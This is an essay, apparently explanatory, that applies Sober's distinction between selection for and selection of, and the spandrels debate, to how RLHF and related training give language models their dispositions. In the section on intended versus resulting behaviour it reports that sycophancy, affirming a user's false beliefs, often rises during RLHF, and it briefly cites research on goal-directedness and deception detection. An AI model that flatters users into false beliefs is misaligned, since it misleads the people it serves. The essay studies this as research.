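# Selection for and selection of: rewarded traits and byproducts in trained neural networks

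## How training gives a model its dispositions

In the philosophy of biology, Elliott Sober distinguished "selection for" traits that spread because they help organisms succeed from "selection of" traits that spread for any reason, including a link to some useful trait. A similar distinction applies to large language models. Training strengthens whatever accompanies a good score, so a trained model has some dispositions (stable tendencies to behave a certain way in a certain kind of situation) that earned the score and others that came along with them. A disposition can be as small as a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a spate of goblin metaphors in the company's models to a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

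### Learning from text

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a piece of text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). During pretraining, the network predicts each next token in passages from a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. A number called the loss measures how far these predictions are from the tokens that came next, and each training step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

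During pretraining, the network acquires tendencies to continue text the way text usually continues, and helpfulness plays no part. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009.

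Supervised fine-tuning comes next, and it uses the same loss on different text. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, and the network learns to predict the answers. They leave the prompts out of the loss so that the network does not learn to write users' questions. A pretrained model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about Germany and Italy, whereas a fine-tuned one answers that it is Paris. In Lambert's account, the early recipe needed about 10,000 such examples; Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. Because the loss covers every token of the example answer, the network learns the writers' phrasing along with their facts.

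### Scores from human comparisons

Fine-tuning gives the model one answer to imitate, which helps little when people can recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one. Developers therefore ask people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in agreement with those choices. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents this as a way to save labour, since the reward model can score any number of new answers without a person reading them.

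The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer leaves these probabilities the same. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

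The formula does not record why a person preferred an answer, so any feature of the text that helps predict the choice can raise the score, whether or not the developers care about it. Lambert therefore calls the reward at best a proxy for what the developers want.

### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for moving away

In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes one or more answers to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The model's distribution over answers is called its policy, and the distribution it had before the reward-based stage under discussion is called the base policy. The base policy is usually the fine-tuned model's policy, although "base model" refers to the network straight out of pretraining.

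The training algorithm seeks the policy π that makes the following as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π₀ is the base policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A larger β penalizes departures from the base policy more heavily, which keeps the model closer to it.

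This problem has an exact solution on paper. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set it out (their β runs the other way, so that a larger value means more pressure). In the notation above, the best policy gives each answer the probability

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base policy gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer one scores two points higher. With β at 1 the rarer answer rises to about 45%, and with β at 0.5 to about 86%. An answer with no probability at all under the base policy stays at zero however high its score would be. On this picture reinforcement learning reweights what the model already does, and the mix it starts from matters as much as the reward.

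The penalty's effect in practice is less clear. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of reward models to text, included it to stop the policy from drifting too far. *Back to Basics* (2024) calls it crucial because the model's text loses coherence without it. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a weight of only 0.001 and suggests that the term "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty typically lowered the score by less than 0.1. Attributing an old habit's survival to the penalty therefore requires checking how large the penalty was in that run.

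Training recipes have also grown longer since these papers. Many models now go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code, without a reward model. Lambert describes recipes of 2026 in which developers train several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them; Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. "The reward" for a current model can therefore refer to a dozen different signals. A claim that a trait is a byproduct, meaning that it spread without itself raising the score, is unclear unless the writer specifies which signal produced the score.

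### What a single step changes

All of these stages alter the network in the same way, by gradient steps. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss, and the step moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. In reinforcement learning the step aims at raising the expected score, and the quantity it follows is called the policy gradient. In its simplest form the rule is

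change in parameters = η · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where η is a small step size and the last factor gives the direction that would make this answer more probable. Practical versions first subtract a baseline, such as the average score of other answers to the same prompt, so that below-average answers become less probable.

When an output scores well, training changes every parameter that contributed to it, in proportion to how much each contributed. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) describes this for networks in general. Each step increases the weight on features that correlate with the target, and it also adjusts the parameters that feed into those features so as to strengthen them. The update rule has no term for a parameter's purpose, so if the same parameters also shape the tone of answers to quite different questions, that tone may shift too.

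Standard RLHF gives the entire answer one score, so when an answer scores well, a correct fact, a polite opening and a superfluous list all receive the same credit. A single training step cannot separate their contributions, but training on later samples may do so if some good answers omit the list.

Neither complication appears in the exact solution above, because Shapira and colleagues deliberately leave out the parameters and let the policy for each prompt take any form. A real network has to answer all prompts with one set of parameters.

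### Dispositions and goals

Attributing a goal is a stronger claim than attributing a disposition, because a goal is an internal state that steers behaviour towards an outcome across different situations. Someone who says "sorry" whenever a stranger bumps into them has a disposition, which may be only a reflex. Someone who wants to avoid a quarrel may also say "sorry", but if the apology doesn't work, they will try something else, such as making a joke or moving to another seat.

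A model might end each answer with an offer of further help. This habit is a disposition even if no goal lies behind it. If the model had the goal of prolonging conversations, one would expect it to pursue that goal in other ways when it cannot make the offer, such as by holding back half of an answer or asking needless questions.

Such flexibility is hard to test for because an agent that lacks the ability to reach a goal can look the same from outside as one that lacks the goal, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. The study therefore checked the agent's abilities before altering its surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. Because the behavioural evidence was inconclusive, the study also examined the network's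 internal activations for information about the goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that research on animals can start from good guesses about feeding, fleeing and mating, whereas researchers still disagree about which drives language models have, if any.

Some philosophers would decide whether a system has goals by looking at how it learned. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a heart, which has a function it can perform well or badly but pursues no goal. He says the same of AlexNet, an image classifier that learned to label pictures correctly but whose labels had no effect on which picture came next. He does attribute goals to DQN, a system that learned Atari games from the score, because it came to choose moves for the later rewards they made possible. Pretraining resembles AlexNet's training, so on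 this account a model trained only to predict the next word has no goals, however purposeful its text may seem.

RLHF is hard to classify under Butlin's account. If the whole answer counts as one action, the model makes a single choice and receives a single reward, and Butlin holds that systems built for such problems are not generally agents. If each token counts as an action, earlier tokens do affect later inputs, and the score evaluates the whole sequence. Butlin does not resolve this question for chatbots. He also says that his account is not meant to describe having a goal in mind, so even if it clearly classified a chatbot as an agent, that would not establish the kind of internal state defined above.

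### Intended, rewarded and resulting behaviour

What a model's developers intended, what the reward signal scored highly and what the model ended up doing can all differ, even in a very simple system. People often explain a model's behaviour by describing what its developers wanted, but that may not be why the model behaves as it does. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F and earns one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of that. The thermostat can settle at 68.5°F without losing any points. It can also switch the heater on and off far more often than necessary, provided that the room stays in the band. The designer wanted neither behaviour, and the reward allowed both without favouring either over the alternatives.

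In language models, what the developers intended, what the training signal favoured and how the trained model behaves each require different evidence. Published guidelines and instructions to raters provide evidence of what the developers intended. Finding out what the signal favoured requires scoring answers with it. The resulting behaviour can be seen only in samples from the trained model, preferably compared with samples from the base policy. This behaviour can differ greatly from what the developers intended. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false, often increases during the stage that developers added to reduce misalignment. That increase alone does not show whether the reward favoured agreement or whether agreement was a byproduct of something else.

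Using Sober's vocabulary for such questions means calling training a selection process. Here "selection" means only that reward or loss strengthens some behaviours more than others. Philosophers dispute whether training is selection in the full biological sense. *Learning and Selection* (2008) requires repeated rounds of copying, with variants that differ in how well they get copied. By that standard, waves that grind down the softer rocks on a beach only sort the rocks. A pigeon that learns to peck a button for food comes much closer to selection, though many other kinds of learning fall short.

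In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) drops the requirements of reproduction and a population. He counts gradient descent as cumulative selection on a network's parameters, but distinguishes it from natural selection. He concedes that the gradient biases the variation, whereas mutations are random, and compares this to selective breeding. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves that a single network follows gradient descent with some added noise when it undergoes small random mutations that are accepted or rejected according to their effect on the loss.

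The thin sense of selection is enough to ask which of a model's behaviors were rewarded and which were byproducts. It requires only a score, something that caused the score, and a change in the network that results from the score.

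## Sober's distinction and the objections to it

### The sorting toy

Sober introduced his distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy, a cylinder holding balls of three sizes. Discs with holes divide the cylinder into levels, and the top disc has larger holes than the discs below it. All the large balls are red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. If a child gathers the balls at the top and shakes the toy, the red balls stay there, the yellow balls settle in the middle and the green balls fall to the bottom.

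Suppose that reaching the bottom counts as success. Every ball that succeeds is both small and green, so there is selection of small balls and of green balls. But the balls got through the holes because they were small, and their colour made no difference, so there is selection for smallness but not for greenness.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, admits that it is arbitrary to count reaching the bottom of the toy as success. If staying at the top counted instead, there would be selection for being large. Either way, the toy sorts by size. In nature, success means surviving and reproducing, so nobody has to stipulate it.

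Under Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it, whatever the cause. Hearts, for example, pump blood and also make a thumping noise. In a population where only some animals have hearts, the animals that thump are fitter on average than the silent ones, but only because they also pump blood.

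Selection for a trait does not guarantee that it spreads. A trait can help the animals that have it and still become rarer, if it usually comes with another trait that does them more harm. People who describe a trait as "selected for" usually mean that it spread because it helped. Sober calls such a trait an adaptation. Hearts are an adaptation for pumping blood if they evolved because there was selection for them, and that selection happened because they pumped blood.

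### The counterfactual test

A causal claim of this kind implies counterfactuals, and Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, uses two of them as the test for the toy. If a small ball had been a different colour, it would still have reached the bottom. If it had kept its colour but been large, it would not have. Both counterfactuals change only the ball, not the holes or the shaking.

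Biologists can run the test as an experiment. Sober imagines stopping hearts from pumping while they still make noise, and then muffling the noise while they still pump. If two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can disable each one separately and then both, and compare how well the organisms do.

The counterfactuals are a test for the cause, and they can mislead when a second cause would have produced the same result. Suppose the toy also had a side chute that opened only for green balls. A small green ball that fell through the holes would still have reached the bottom if it had been large, because the chute would have let it in, or if it had been yellow, because it would still have fit through the holes. On a simple reading of the test, neither property mattered, although the ball got through because of its size. Sober mentions this problem, which philosophers call overdetermination,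 and treats it as a reason to state the counterfactuals more carefully.

### Traits that always occur together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made the best-known attack on the distinction. Fodor had already traced the problem to intensionality in *Against Darwinism*. A phrase is intensional if replacing one description with another that fits exactly the same things can turn a true statement into a false one. In the toy, the green balls are the small balls, so any statement about selection of the green balls is equally true of the small ones. But "selection for" is intensional, because there is selection for smallness and none for greenness. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini asked what in a mindless process could make such a difference.

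Sober reconstructs their argument as follows, for two traits that exactly the same organisms have:

1. If there is selection for one trait and not for the other, certain counterfactuals must be true. For example, if the traits came apart, the first would spread and the second would not.
2. These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about selection for traits.
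3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about selection for traits.

It follows that there is never selection for one such trait without selection for the other. Applied to hearts, the argument implies that if there was selection for pumping blood, there was also selection for thumping.

Sober accepts that the counterfactuals must hold and that natural selection is mindless. But he rejects Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument that no law can cover whether a trait helps because this depends too heavily on circumstances, since being big helps some creatures and being small helps others. Sober answers that a law can mention the circumstances.

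His example is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population of 60 males and 40 females produces 120 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring each and the females three. If mating is random and rearing a son takes the same resources as rearing a daughter, a parent that produces only daughters will on average have more grandchildren than one that produces only sons. Whenever males are in the majority, there is selection for producing daughters. This generalization holds for any population that meets the conditions, including imaginary ones, so it supports counterfactuals.

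One might object that the model is mathematical and that a law of nature has to be discovered empirically. Sober replies that the argument fails either way. If mathematical models count as laws, then there are laws about selection for traits. If they don't, the counterfactuals can be true without laws, because the models already support them.

In an update to the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) maintain their position on laws. They write that the law of gravity needs only masses and distances, whereas laws of evolution would need a separate variable for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. They also deny that models such as Fisher's describe a causal mechanism. They may well be right that no single law covers all of evolution, but Sober never claimed that one did. He grants that an even sex ratio and altruism have little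 in common except that there can be selection for both. His argument needs only a collection of models that each cover some circumstances.

Sober also questions the premise that only a mind or a law could make the counterfactuals true. Fodor had discussed a version of the toy in which the holes are round, the round marbles are red and the square marbles are another colour. He conceded that this version sorts for shape, and explained why by describing how it works. Sober asks why the way nature works could not settle what is selected for in the same way. A similar question arises from the book's claim that Napoleon could have lost at Waterloo because of the mud without there being any law about mud. If so, a statement about why hearts spread could also be true without a law about hearts. Sober's reply here is probably his most damaging, since it would succeed even if biology had no laws.

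### Whether there is a fact and whether anyone can know it

Critics of adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits by what they were selected for, usually complain that biologists tell a plausible story about a trait and do too little to check it. Sober took Fodor to be making the more radical claim that even a perfect experiment would be useless because there is nothing for it to discover.

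In their update, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call that view "preposterous" and deny ever having held it. They agree that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes success, and that scientists can often discover it, for instance by suppressing one trait and seeing whether the effect persists. They object that the theory of natural selection cannot explain how selection itself would separate a cause from something that always accompanies it. In their view, selection depends only on how strongly a trait correlates with success, and two traits that always occur together correlate with it equally. Natural selection has no breeder who could tell us, as a sheep breeder can, that she wanted better wool and got floppy ears by accident.

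The book itself is less clear than this. It states that what the toy does to the marbles does not depend on their colour, but a page later, in a passage Sober quotes, it states that one could just as well describe the toy as sorting for colour.

If we take the stated position at face value, it is hard to see what remains of the objection. The toy doesn't need to distinguish size from colour, because there is selection for size as long as a hole lets small balls through whatever their colour. Scientists do have to distinguish the two, which they can do by making balls with new combinations of size and colour.

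In the update, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argue that Sober's definition is circular. If "there was selection for this trait" means that the trait caused success, then we cannot explain the selection by saying that the trait caused success. That would be like explaining why John is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor. They compare this with the mistake of psychologists who defended the law of effect, the principle that reinforcement strengthens a response, by making it true by definition.

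Sober accepts that the two phrases mean the same thing and concludes that no mechanism has to connect them. Evolutionary theory explains why a trait is common now, and the definition does not make that explanation empty. For example, "Hearts are common because pumping blood helped earlier animals to reproduce" is a claim about history that could have been false, since hearts might have spread by chance.

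In practice, we may be unable to find out which trait was selected for. Suppose two traits always occurred together in a population that has since died out. Nobody can experiment on that population, and its records may be equally consistent with either trait having helped. A regression on those records could not separate the effects of the two traits. That would be a reason to withhold judgement about which trait helped, but not to deny that one of them did.

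### Warm coats, flies and "fitness-enhancing" things

Goode and Griffiths (1995) objected to how other philosophers were using the counterfactual test, not to Sober's toy. They tried to show that the test leads to absurd results when people use it carelessly.

These philosophers wanted to explain what an animal's mental state represents by what such states had helped its ancestors to detect. Their standard case was the leopard frog, which shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past at the right distance and speed. In the simplified version philosophers use, most such things were flies where frogs evolved. The frog's state could therefore represent a fly, food, or merely a dark moving thing.

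Defenders of the approach tried to choose between these with counterfactuals. They argued that frogs would not have evolved this detector if the dark moving things had been pellets, and would have evolved a detector for red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. They concluded that the state represents flies. But a similar pair of counterfactuals favours food over flies, because frogs would have had no use for a fly detector if flies had not been edible. Goode and Griffiths took the argument further, noting that if food had not been fitness-enhancing, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever was. The frog's state would then represent "a fitness-enhancing thing", and Artiga points out that every other animal representation would too.

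They gave the polar bear's coat as a second example. The coat is thick, which makes it warm and heavy. A warm, light coat would still have spread, but a heavy, cold one would not have, so the test correctly implies that there was selection for warmth and none for weight. But the test gives an absurd result when warmth is compared with being fitness-enhancing. A coat that was warm but did not enhance fitness would not have spread, whereas one that enhanced fitness without being warm would have. By the same reasoning, there was selection for being fitness-enhancing and none for warmth. The argument applies to any trait, including a disposition of a trained model, with "rewarded" in place of "fitness-enhancing".

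Goode and Griffiths concluded that the test works only between properties at the same level of description. If a toy lets a ball through only when it reflects red light, there is selection for being red, and there is also selection for colour and none for size. It would be silly to treat "red" and "coloured" as competing descriptions. In their view, "warm" and "fitness-enhancing" are related in the same way, and so are "fly" and "fitness-enhancing thing". Each description suits a different branch of biology, and there is no need to choose between them.

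Artiga thinks this is the wrong diagnosis. The test fails for "red" and "coloured" because nothing can be red without being coloured, so one of the two cases the test compares is impossible. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, as in a hot country, and a fly need not be good for the frog that eats it. Since one property can occur without the other in these examples, the relation between "red" and "coloured" gives no reason to rule out the test for them.

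He thinks the real mistake is in how the defenders changed the frog example. In Sober's test, we change one property of the cause, keep everything else fixed, and ask whether the same outcome would still have occurred. The frog argument changes the outcome too, because the frogs in the imagined world have a different detector. If we keep the detector that frogs actually have, they starve whether we make flies look like red triangles or turn the dark moving things into pellets. Being a fly, being food, and being dark and moving all helped to cause the detector's success, so a test that separates causes from properties that merely accompany them cannot single out one of the three.

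Letting the detector change also implies that what a frog's state represents today depends on whether other prey was poisonous or too fast to catch, which is hard to believe. Those facts affect whether frogs would have switched to that prey if flies had lacked some protein.

Artiga's diagnosis works well for the fly, but he concedes in a footnote that "fitness-enhancing" is a harder case because philosophers disagree about what kind of property fitness is. Sober's definition suggests a simpler answer for the coat. A fitness-enhancing coat is one that causes reproductive success, so "selection for being fitness-enhancing" would mean that causing success caused success. The test needs a property that we can describe without mentioning success, such as warmth. On this reading, the coat example is a misuse of the test and leaves the distinction intact.

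### An answer that is polite and correct

Sober wrote about organisms, and applying his test to a language model's output is an inference from his work. If a polite and correct answer received a high score from the reward signal in training, the causal question is whether its politeness raised that score and whether its correctness did.

One can find out by writing the three missing variants of the answer and scoring all four with the same signal. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one gene, then the other, then both. The table gives invented scores for three possible signals.

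| Version of the answer | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and correct | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Curt and correct | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Polite and wrong | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Curt and wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under signal A, only correctness raises the score. If politeness became more common in training because the correct answers happened to be polite, it was a byproduct of the reward for correctness. Signal B gives a point for each property, so both are rewarded traits. Signal C gives a point for politeness only when the answer is also correct, so whether politeness raises the score depends on the answer. Original answers with the same high score occurred under all three signals, so we can't tell from that score alone which case we are in.

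The signal has to stay fixed during the test, just as the holes do in the toy, because the test concerns only how a feature of the text affects the score. One could also ask how the reward model would have turned out if the human raters had not cared about manners, but that question is about the reward model's own training. Confusing the two questions would repeat the mistake that Artiga found in the frog argument.

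A training step strengthens a high-scoring answer as a whole, so one update under signal A can make both correctness and politeness more common. Researchers still have to find out which of the two caused the high score.

Sober defines selection for a trait by comparison with the alternatives present in the population. Suppose that training uses signal B and subtracts from each answer's score the average score of several answers to the same prompt. If all of those answers are polite, the point for politeness cancels out, and that prompt produces no selection for politeness even though the signal rewards it. A result for one answer therefore does not show what a whole training run selected for, because that depends on the answers the model produced during training.

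The chute in the toy also has a counterpart. If either politeness or correctness were enough to earn a signal's maximum score, removing only one of them would leave the score unchanged. Scoring the version that is both curt and wrong would reveal the problem, which is one reason to score all four versions.

Perfect correlation between traits is less of an obstacle for trained networks than for an extinct population. Suppose every correct answer the raters preferred was also polite. We then cannot tell from their choices which property they cared about. But the reward model trained on those choices still gives a score to a curt, correct answer, and anyone who has the model can compute it. If the developers have deleted the model, there is still a fact about how it would have scored that answer, though perhaps nobody can recover it.

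## Spandrels and the critique of adaptationism

In 1979, five years before Sober published his distinction, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They complained that biologists assumed natural selection had built nearly every feature of an organism for some use, accepted any use that sounded plausible, and rarely checked what the trait had been selected for.

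### A dome on four arches

Their first example is St Mark's in Venice, where a round dome rests on four round arches. Any dome built this way has a tapering triangular surface between each pair of neighbouring arches, which they call a spandrel. Each spandrel in St Mark's has a mosaic of an evangelist, and below him a man representing a biblical river pours water from a pitcher into the narrowing space. The mosaics in the dome are arranged in four quarters to match, although a round dome doesn't need to be divided that way. The mosaicists were decorating spaces that the arches had already created, but the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the architects had planned the building around them.

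Gould and Lewontin think biologists often make the mistake of splitting an organism into traits and explaining each one as the best design for some function. When a trait is plainly not ideal, these biologists call it a trade-off that contributes to the best possible whole. Gould and Lewontin named this way of thinking after Dr Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, who believes that noses were made to carry spectacles.

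Biologists can divide an organism into the wrong traits before anyone proposes a function for them. Gould and Lewontin's example is the human chin, which results from the interaction of two growth fields in the jaw. They argue that treating the chin as a separate trait leads biologists to the opposite account of how it evolved.

Gould and Lewontin expected colleagues to object that everyone accepts other causes of evolution besides selection. They replied that biologists who accept those causes in principle still tend to ignore them when studying a particular organism. Gould and Lewontin regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould later described their target as the idea that selection is responsible for every feature of an organism's form.

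### The bluebird experiments

Gould and Lewontin criticise the habit of replacing a failed adaptive story with another. For example, biologists once regarded horns and antlers as weapons against predators, and later as symbols of competition among males. Gould and Lewontin allow that the later explanation may be right, but object that when the first one failed, nobody asked whether the structures were for anything.

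Their most detailed case concerns mountain bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning male attacked the model often and his mate less often. By the third time, he attacked the model much less and his mate hardly at all. Barash concluded that a male guards against rivals while another male could still father the young. But the males might have attacked less because they recognised the model. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid.

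Morton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and never saw a male attack his mate after inspecting the model. They suggested that replacement mates might be scarce for eastern males and plentiful for Barash's, so that natural selection could explain both results.

This episode only partly supports the complaint. Barash's explanation led Morton's team to expect something of a related species, and they didn't find it, so adaptive stories can be tested. The biologist David Queller (1995) stresses this point in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, where he says that "stories" is an unkind word for hypotheses, and that testing them takes time when there are millions of species. But Morton's team kept assuming that some adaptive explanation must be correct, and it is hard to think of a result in bluebirds that would have changed their minds.

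Queller mainly objects to the paper's rhetoric. He thinks it persuades through architecture, Voltaire and caricature, and he parodies its style to show how easily such devices mislead. He also argues that Pangloss's reasoning is closer to Gould and Lewontin's than to the adaptationists'. Pangloss says that Europe could not have had chocolate without syphilis, since Columbus's voyages brought both. On that account the disease has no use of its own and is a byproduct, which is one of Gould and Lewontin's own alternatives to adaptation. Queller is right about the disease, but Pangloss also believes that getting both was the best possible outcome, and Gould and Lewontin were comparing him to biologists who explain every flaw as a trade-off.

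Queller also presents the paper as part of a political attack on sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such claims "at best historically incorrect", because the debate over adaptationism was older and wider than that.

### Other ways for a trait to arise

Gould and Lewontin offer several alternatives to the adaptive story:

- **Drift.** A gene variant can spread through a whole population by chance.
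- **Correlated growth.** Selection on one part of the body can change another part that develops along with it.
- **Selection without adaptation.** A mutation that doubles the number of eggs can spread without making the animals better suited to their surroundings.
- **Several equally good solutions.** Two species may solve the same problem differently, with no advantage to either solution.
- **Later use.** Organisms may find a use for a structure that arose for another reason. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba later called such traits exaptations.

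The tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* illustrate correlated growth. A museum label in Boston suggested that they helped the animal get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin don't doubt that it used them for something, but its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. Biologists can test this explanation by studying how the sizes of body parts vary together. If the explanation is correct, then in Sober's terms there was selection of short front legs but no selection for them.

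The list does not show how often each alternative occurs. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* calls the argument "purely qualitative", and a reader could accept every alternative and still believe that most traits are adaptations.

The paper did change which explanations biologists consider. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, constraints and spandrels are now part of textbook biology. Queller is less impressed, citing a survey by Winsor, who found that many papers citing Gould and Lewontin mention alternatives to adaptation, explain why they don't fit the case, and conclude that the trait is an adaptation. But an author who has ruled out the alternatives has done what Gould and Lewontin asked for.

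### Spandrels or pendentives

Architects had a different objection. In *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)*, Steadman explains that a spandrel is ordinarily the leftover space beside an arch in a rectangular frame, with no important structural purpose. The curved triangles under a dome are properly called pendentives. Steadman cites Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, who wrote in 1996 that pendentives carry the dome's load to the columns. Heavy masonry behind them keeps the dome from pushing the columns outwards.

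The philosopher Daniel Dennett had challenged the example on other grounds, claiming that the builders could have used brackets or squinches (small arches across the corners) instead. Mark replied that these would have worked only for much smaller domes. So a dome of that size did need pendentives, but they were more than leftover space.

In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould (1997) answered that the byproducts he meant were the number of pendentives and their roughly triangular shape. The four arches determine both, whatever load the pendentives carry. He also proposed extending "spandrel" to any "spaces left over", in three dimensions as well as two.

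This is a retreat, since the 1979 paper called the triangles themselves byproducts. It is still a good answer, because different properties of one structure can have different explanations. The masonry is there to hold up the dome, and there are four pieces because there are four arches, but neither fact suggests that anyone built the pieces for the evangelists.

The biological argument also still holds, since the bluebird and tyrannosaur examples don't depend on the architectural one. But Gould and Lewontin started with a building because they thought constraints were easy to recognise there, and they overlooked the structural function of their main example. Byproducts can evidently be as hard to recognise by eye as adaptations.

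### Three kinds of adaptationism

Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, argues that the debate has lasted partly because people use one word for three different views:

- **Empirical adaptationism** is a claim about nature. Selection is so powerful, and the variation it works on so unconstrained, that biologists can largely predict and explain the outcome of evolution from selection alone.
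- **Explanatory adaptationism** is a claim about what matters. The apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology, and selection solves it.
- **Methodological adaptationism** is advice. Biologists should begin by looking for adaptation and good design.

None of these views implies another. If most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and drift, as Motoo Kimura's neutral theory claims, that would count against empirical adaptationism. But Richard Dawkins, whom Godfrey-Smith takes to be an explanatory adaptationist, can accept Kimura's claim, because even if selection accounted for only 1% of molecular change, that 1% could include everything that lets an eye see.

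Biologists can test the empirical view, at least in part. Steven Orzack and Sober proposed comparing a model that includes only selection with one that also includes all the other factors. If the simpler model predicts nearly as well in most cases, empirical adaptationism is vindicated. Godfrey-Smith, following an objection by Brandon and Rausher, points out that a simple model built on something else, such as drift, might predict just as well. He would therefore also compare selection models with models of similar complexity built on other factors.

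Such a contest cannot settle the explanatory view, because that view depends partly on which questions people find important. Kimura thought a true theory of neutral genes was valuable whether or not it explained any adaptation.

The methodological view depends on whether its advice leads to good research. If Gould and Lewontin are right that the advice encourages careless storytelling, that is a reason to reject it, but it does not show that selection is weak. A biologist who thinks selection is often weak may still start by working out the best design, because the way a real animal departs from that design may reveal what other factors shaped the animal.

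Godfrey-Smith suggests that George Williams may have held the opposite combination, accepting empirical adaptationism and rejecting the methodological kind. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), Williams favoured selection as an explanation but also attacked biologists who carelessly explained traits as good for the group. He called adaptation "a special and onerous concept that should not be used unnecessarily", in a passage that *The Elephant and the Spandrel* quotes. He thought biologists should call a trait an adaptation only when they can show that selection produced it.

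Godfrey-Smith wrote only about biology, but his distinction can be extended to trained models. One could claim that reward explains most of a model's dispositions, or that it explains the abilities most in need of explanation, such as solving hard mathematics problems. One could also merely recommend asking first what reward a behaviour earned in training. Evidence that hundreds of a model's verbal habits were byproducts would cast doubt on the first claim without affecting the second.

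### The adaptationist fallacy and its opposite

The adaptationist fallacy is to infer from a trait's presence or usefulness that it was selected for. The conclusion may be true, but it does not follow, because a trait can be present through drift or correlated growth and can become useful long after it arose. It would be the same fallacy to infer that training rewarded a behaviour just because a language model shows it, or because the behaviour would help the model achieve something.

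The opposite error is to declare a trait a byproduct without a test, which is tempting when the trait looks useless. According to *Low internal air space in plants with crassulacean acid metabolism*, biologists often consider the human chin a spandrel because it does not appear to aid survival. That is weak evidence, since the chin may have a function nobody has thought of, or may have had one in the past.

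The fact that nobody wanted a trait in a language model does not make it a byproduct. OpenAI's goblin metaphors were unwelcome, but the reward could still have favoured them directly. A test showing that the metaphors did not raise the score would not be enough to establish that they were a byproduct, because a habit can also spread by chance. That claim would also require identifying the trait that the reward did favour and how it was linked to the metaphors.

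Williams's rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a trait is an adaptation. Calling a behaviour a byproduct is also a claim about causes and should meet the same standard, although Williams was not writing about byproducts. Until someone has tested either claim, it is more accurate to call the behaviour unexplained.

### What counts as one trait of a model

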